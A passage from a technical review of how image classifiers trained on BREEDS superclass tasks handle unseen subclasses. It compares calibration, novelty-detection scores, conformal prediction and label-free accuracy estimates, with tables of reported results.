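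Su and colleagues argue that temperature scaling can't fix this because it changes the confidence values but not their order. But with more than two classes, it can change the order. Suppose a task has 17 superclasses. In one photograph, the top answer's logit is 2 higher than that of its only serious rival. In another, it is 5 higher than those of all 16 rivals. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.88 and 0.90, but at T = 2 they are 0.73 and 0.43. It is not yet known how much this matters in practice, but researchers could find out by measuring the AUC again after scaling.

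### Detecting new subclasses

If software could recognise that a photograph shows a new subclass, a developer could lower the confidence for that photograph or ask a person to check it. Su and colleagues tried three standard scores from out-of-distribution detection:

- Maximum probability. A photograph counts as more novel if the model's confidence is lower.
- Energy. This combines the raw scores of all the superclasses, before the network converts them to probabilities.
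- Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far an image's features lie from the average of the nearest known class, allowing for how much the features normally vary.

The table shows each score's AUC, which here is the probability that the score ranks a random image of a new subclass as more novel than a random image of a familiar one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | Maximum probability | Energy | Mahalanobis distance |
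|---|---|---|---|
| IN-25 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Living-17 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Non-living-26 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| iNat-25 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

A value of 0.72 is too low for most practical uses. With a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images, maximum probability flagged only 12% to 16% of images from new subclasses on the three tasks made from ImageNet. In a set of 1,000 images, 100 of them from new subclasses, it would flag 45 familiar images and at most 16 new ones. On iNat-25 it flagged 6% of images from new subclasses, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

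The weak confidence signal is mostly a response to novelty rather than to the model's additional mistakes on new subclasses. When Su and colleagues repeated the test on only the images that the model classified correctly, the values for maximum probability and energy fell by at most 0.04.

Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than chance. Training a network only on the label "dog" doesn't require it to separate breeds, so its features for a new breed can fall among those of familiar subclasses. This helps accuracy if those subclasses are dogs, but if they are wolves, it causes an error that Mahalanobis distance can't detect.

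### The effect of pretraining

All these networks started from random weights. As a control, Su and colleagues also tested a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. It was better calibrated on IN-25, where ECE rose by 12.8 points from source to target instead of 19.2. The accuracy gap was only slightly smaller, so most of the improvement came from a larger drop in confidence on new subclasses, 14.5 points instead of 11.2.

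The Mahalanobis distance also became useful, as its AUC rose from 0.453 to 0.747. Once a network has learned to separate many breeds, its features can be used to detect an unfamiliar one.

For each point of accuracy lost to new subclasses, the pretrained network's confidence fell by 0.52 points, compared with 0.37 for the network trained from scratch. For each point lost to image corruption, it fell by 0.56 points, compared with 0.76. Pretraining thus made confidence respond about equally to the two kinds of shift, partly by making it respond less to corruption.

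The study covers one network on one dataset and includes no models pretrained on images and text from the web. The main results come from a single random seed. Su and colleagues say a second seed gave calibration gaps of similar size, but they give no figures.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach to uncertainty. It outputs a set of labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A clear photograph might get the set {dog} and a difficult one {dog, wolf, fox}. The standard method has three steps:

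1. Take n labelled images that the model did not train on. For each, calculate a score that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, such as 1 minus that probability.
2. Sort the scores and find the threshold q at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. With 99 images and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new image, output every label whose score is at most q.

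If q is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. A photograph with probabilities of 0.5 for "dog", 0.3 for "wolf" and 0.15 for "fox" gets the set {dog, wolf}.

The coverage guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated, as long as the labelled images and the new ones come from the same distribution. It applies only to average coverage across all images. For example, the prediction sets might contain the right label for 98% of birds and 82% of reptiles, which averages 90% when the two are equally common. If all the new photographs show reptiles, coverage falls to 82%.

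Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, address this problem when the new mixture is unknown. They train a second classifier to estimate the probability λ_k that an image belongs to group k. The threshold is then the smallest q that satisfies:

Σ_k λ_k × m_k(q) / (n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Here n_k is the number of labelled images in group k, and m_k(q) is the number of those with a score of at most q. If an image is almost certainly a reptile, the threshold depends almost entirely on the scores of the labelled reptile images.

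One version calculates a separate threshold for each image, and the proof of its guarantee assumes that the group probabilities are well calibrated in every test mixture. A second version averages the probabilities over the whole test set and uses a single threshold, so they only need to be right on average. A third version needs no group labels and gives more weight to labelled images whose features resemble those of the new image, but Wang and colleagues support it only with experiments.

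The image tests used nodes from the third level of an ImageNet hierarchy built with the BREEDS method. One setup had 26 groups of three ImageNet classes each, and the other had 15 groups of 17. The tests used 100 random mixtures of the groups, with a coverage target of 90%. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of coverage for a vision transformer, in percent.

| Method | 26 groups | 15 groups |
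|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | 90.5 ± 2.6 | 90.2 ± 2.4 |
| A threshold for each image | 91.0 ± 0.9 | 90.0 ± 0.5 |
| One threshold for each test set | 91.2 ± 0.6 | 90.1 ± 0.3 |

Standard conformal prediction was right on average but missed the target for many individual mixtures. The adapted versions stayed much closer to it.

This does not make the method safe for unseen subclasses, because a dog breed missing from the calibration data has no scores to weight. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, only the proportions of the groups change, and every test group also has labelled calibration images. The models predict the original ImageNet classes rather than the broad groups, so the experiment is closer to a change in class frequencies than to the standard BREEDS test.

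Weighting by similarity is unlikely to help either. Su and colleagues point out that almost no calibration images resemble a new subclass. The images with the most similar features may come from familiar subclasses that the model classifies well, which would make the threshold too strict.

Coverage could fall sharply. The ResNet-50 that Su and colleagues trained on Living-17 had a source accuracy of 89.2%, so prediction sets with 90% coverage on source images would rarely need more than one label. The model's top answer was right for only 56.8% of target images, so coverage there would probably be much closer to 57% than to 90%.

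### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer with unlabelled photographs of new subclasses may want to know how often the model classifies them correctly. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence. For the ResNet-50 on Living-17, this estimate is 84.4%, 27.6 points above the model's actual accuracy.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence. It chooses a threshold t on labelled source images so that the share with confidence below t equals the model's error rate:

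share of source images with confidence below t = source error

estimated target error = share of target images with confidence below t

If the model gets 10% of source images wrong and 10% of them have a confidence below 0.7, then t is 0.7. If 25% of the unlabelled target images fall below 0.7, the estimated target accuracy is 75%.

The method estimates accuracy correctly when the number of wrong answers above the threshold t equals the number of right answers below it, because the two kinds of mistake then cancel out. High confidence in wrong answers upsets this balance. For example, suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 target images wrong. If 200 of the wrong answers and 60 of the right ones fall below t, the estimated accuracy is 74%, but the true accuracy is 60%.

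Garg and colleagues tested the method on the BREEDS tasks with networks they trained from scratch. The table shows the average absolute error of the accuracy estimates for DenseNet-121 after temperature scaling, in percentage points. The version of average thresholded confidence in the table uses the negative entropy of the probabilities, Σ p_j log p_j, as its score instead of the highest probability.

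| Task | Average confidence, familiar subclasses | Average confidence, new subclasses | Thresholded confidence, familiar subclasses | Thresholded confidence, new subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10.9 | 21.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Entity-30 | 14.3 | 26.3 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Living-17 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| Non-living-26 | 16.1 | 29.9 | 10.3 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence was the better method everywhere, but its errors were larger for new subclasses than for familiar ones on all four tasks. Results for ResNet-50 were similar, with errors between 9.9 and 15.7 points on new subclasses. Most of the test sets also contain corrupted images, so these figures don't measure the effect of new subclasses alone. Comparing familiar and new subclasses is more informative because both have the same corruptions.

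The relationship between confidence and accuracy on corrupted images doesn't accurately predict how much accuracy a model loses on unseen subclasses. When Su and colleagues corrupted images in Living-17, accuracy fell by about 1.7 points for each point of confidence lost. Applying that ratio to the 8.9 points of confidence lost on new subclasses predicts a 15-point loss of accuracy, less than half of the actual 32.4. Garg and colleagues tried a similar correction by fitting a line on shifts that involved only familiar subclasses. On Living-17, this reduced the error of a method based on differences in confidence from 24.3 to 13.7 points, but thresholded confidence had an error of 10.1 without such fitting.

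It has been proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift, because the same unlabelled images can be consistent with different correct labels, and each set of labels gives a different accuracy. For example, Entity-30 counts knee pads as footwear, but nothing in a photograph of a knee pad shows this.

The proof that thresholded confidence can work concerns a simple problem with two features, one of which is sometimes misleading. Only the share of examples where that feature misleads changes between source and target. This shifts the proportions of known groups, so the proof does not cover new ones.

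### Bounds from disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for an upper bound on the error instead of a best estimate. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original model on source images and disagree with it on target images. If a simple critic can do this, the correct labels might also differ from the model's answers on the target domain; if none can, a large increase in error is less plausible.

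The disagreement discrepancy Δ is the share of target images on which the two classifiers disagree, minus the same share for source images. The bound is:

target error ≤ source error + Δ + √[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)]

The last term allows for chance variation in samples of n_S source and n_T target images, and δ is the acceptable probability that this variation makes the bound fail. Suppose the source error is 10% and the critic disagrees with the model on 3% of source images and 45% of target images. Then Δ is 42 points, and the bound on target error is 52% plus the last term. With 1,700 images from each domain, as in Living-17, and δ = 0.01, that term adds 8 points.

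The bound also assumes that the correct labels do not produce a larger discrepancy than the critic does, which is why the title includes "almost". Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, which take either the network's features or its final class scores as input, and consider it unlikely that the correct labels would produce a larger discrepancy than the worst-case linear critic.

The comparison of methods covers 11 datasets, including the four BREEDS tasks. The table leaves out models trained with methods such as DANN. An estimate counts as safe if it does not overstate the model's accuracy.

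| Method | Average error (points) | Safe estimates | Average overstatement when unsafe (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| Disagreement bound, features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Disagreement bound, class scores | 15.0 | 99% | 0.1 |
| The same, without the last term | 8.3 | 76% | 7.2 |

Thresholded confidence was closer to the true accuracy on average, but it overstated accuracy in 70% of cases, and by more when the true accuracy was low. The disagreement bound almost never overstated accuracy but tended to underestimate it. For a medical classifier, where overstating accuracy could be dangerous, those low estimates may be worth accepting.

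Rosenfeld and Garg pool their errors over all the datasets, so the table doesn't show how tight the bound is on BREEDS. It must be loose for some of the BREEDS test sets, because the last term alone adds at least 18 points for the smallest, which has 68 images. They trained the BREEDS networks from random weights, so pretraining on the held-out subclasses did not make the test easier.

Disagreement-based error estimates call for caution on new subclasses because a critic can limit its disagreement to target images only if the network's features or scores differ between the source and target domains. To cover the 32.4-point accuracy gap on Living-17, the critic's disagreements would have to distinguish source from target images with about 66% accuracy. DANN makes this harder by deliberately removing differences between domains, and the share of safe estimates fell from 99% to 75% for methods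 of this kind. Training on superclass labels may have a similar but milder effect, since it also gives a new breed features like those of familiar ones.

*ODD* (2025) tries to make the bound less pessimistic. Where source and target images overlap, it discourages the critic from disagreeing with the model, because the source labels already give the right answer there. This gave tighter bounds on artificial two-dimensional data. On BREEDS, it could help with an unseen terrier breed that looks much like one in the training data, provided the network doesn't also give a lioness features similar to those of domestic cats.

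Developers who can label even a few target images should probably do so. If the true accuracy is near 50%, an accuracy estimate from 100 randomly chosen labelled images would be off by about 4 points on average. That is less than the error of thresholded confidence on new subclasses in any of the four BREEDS tasks.
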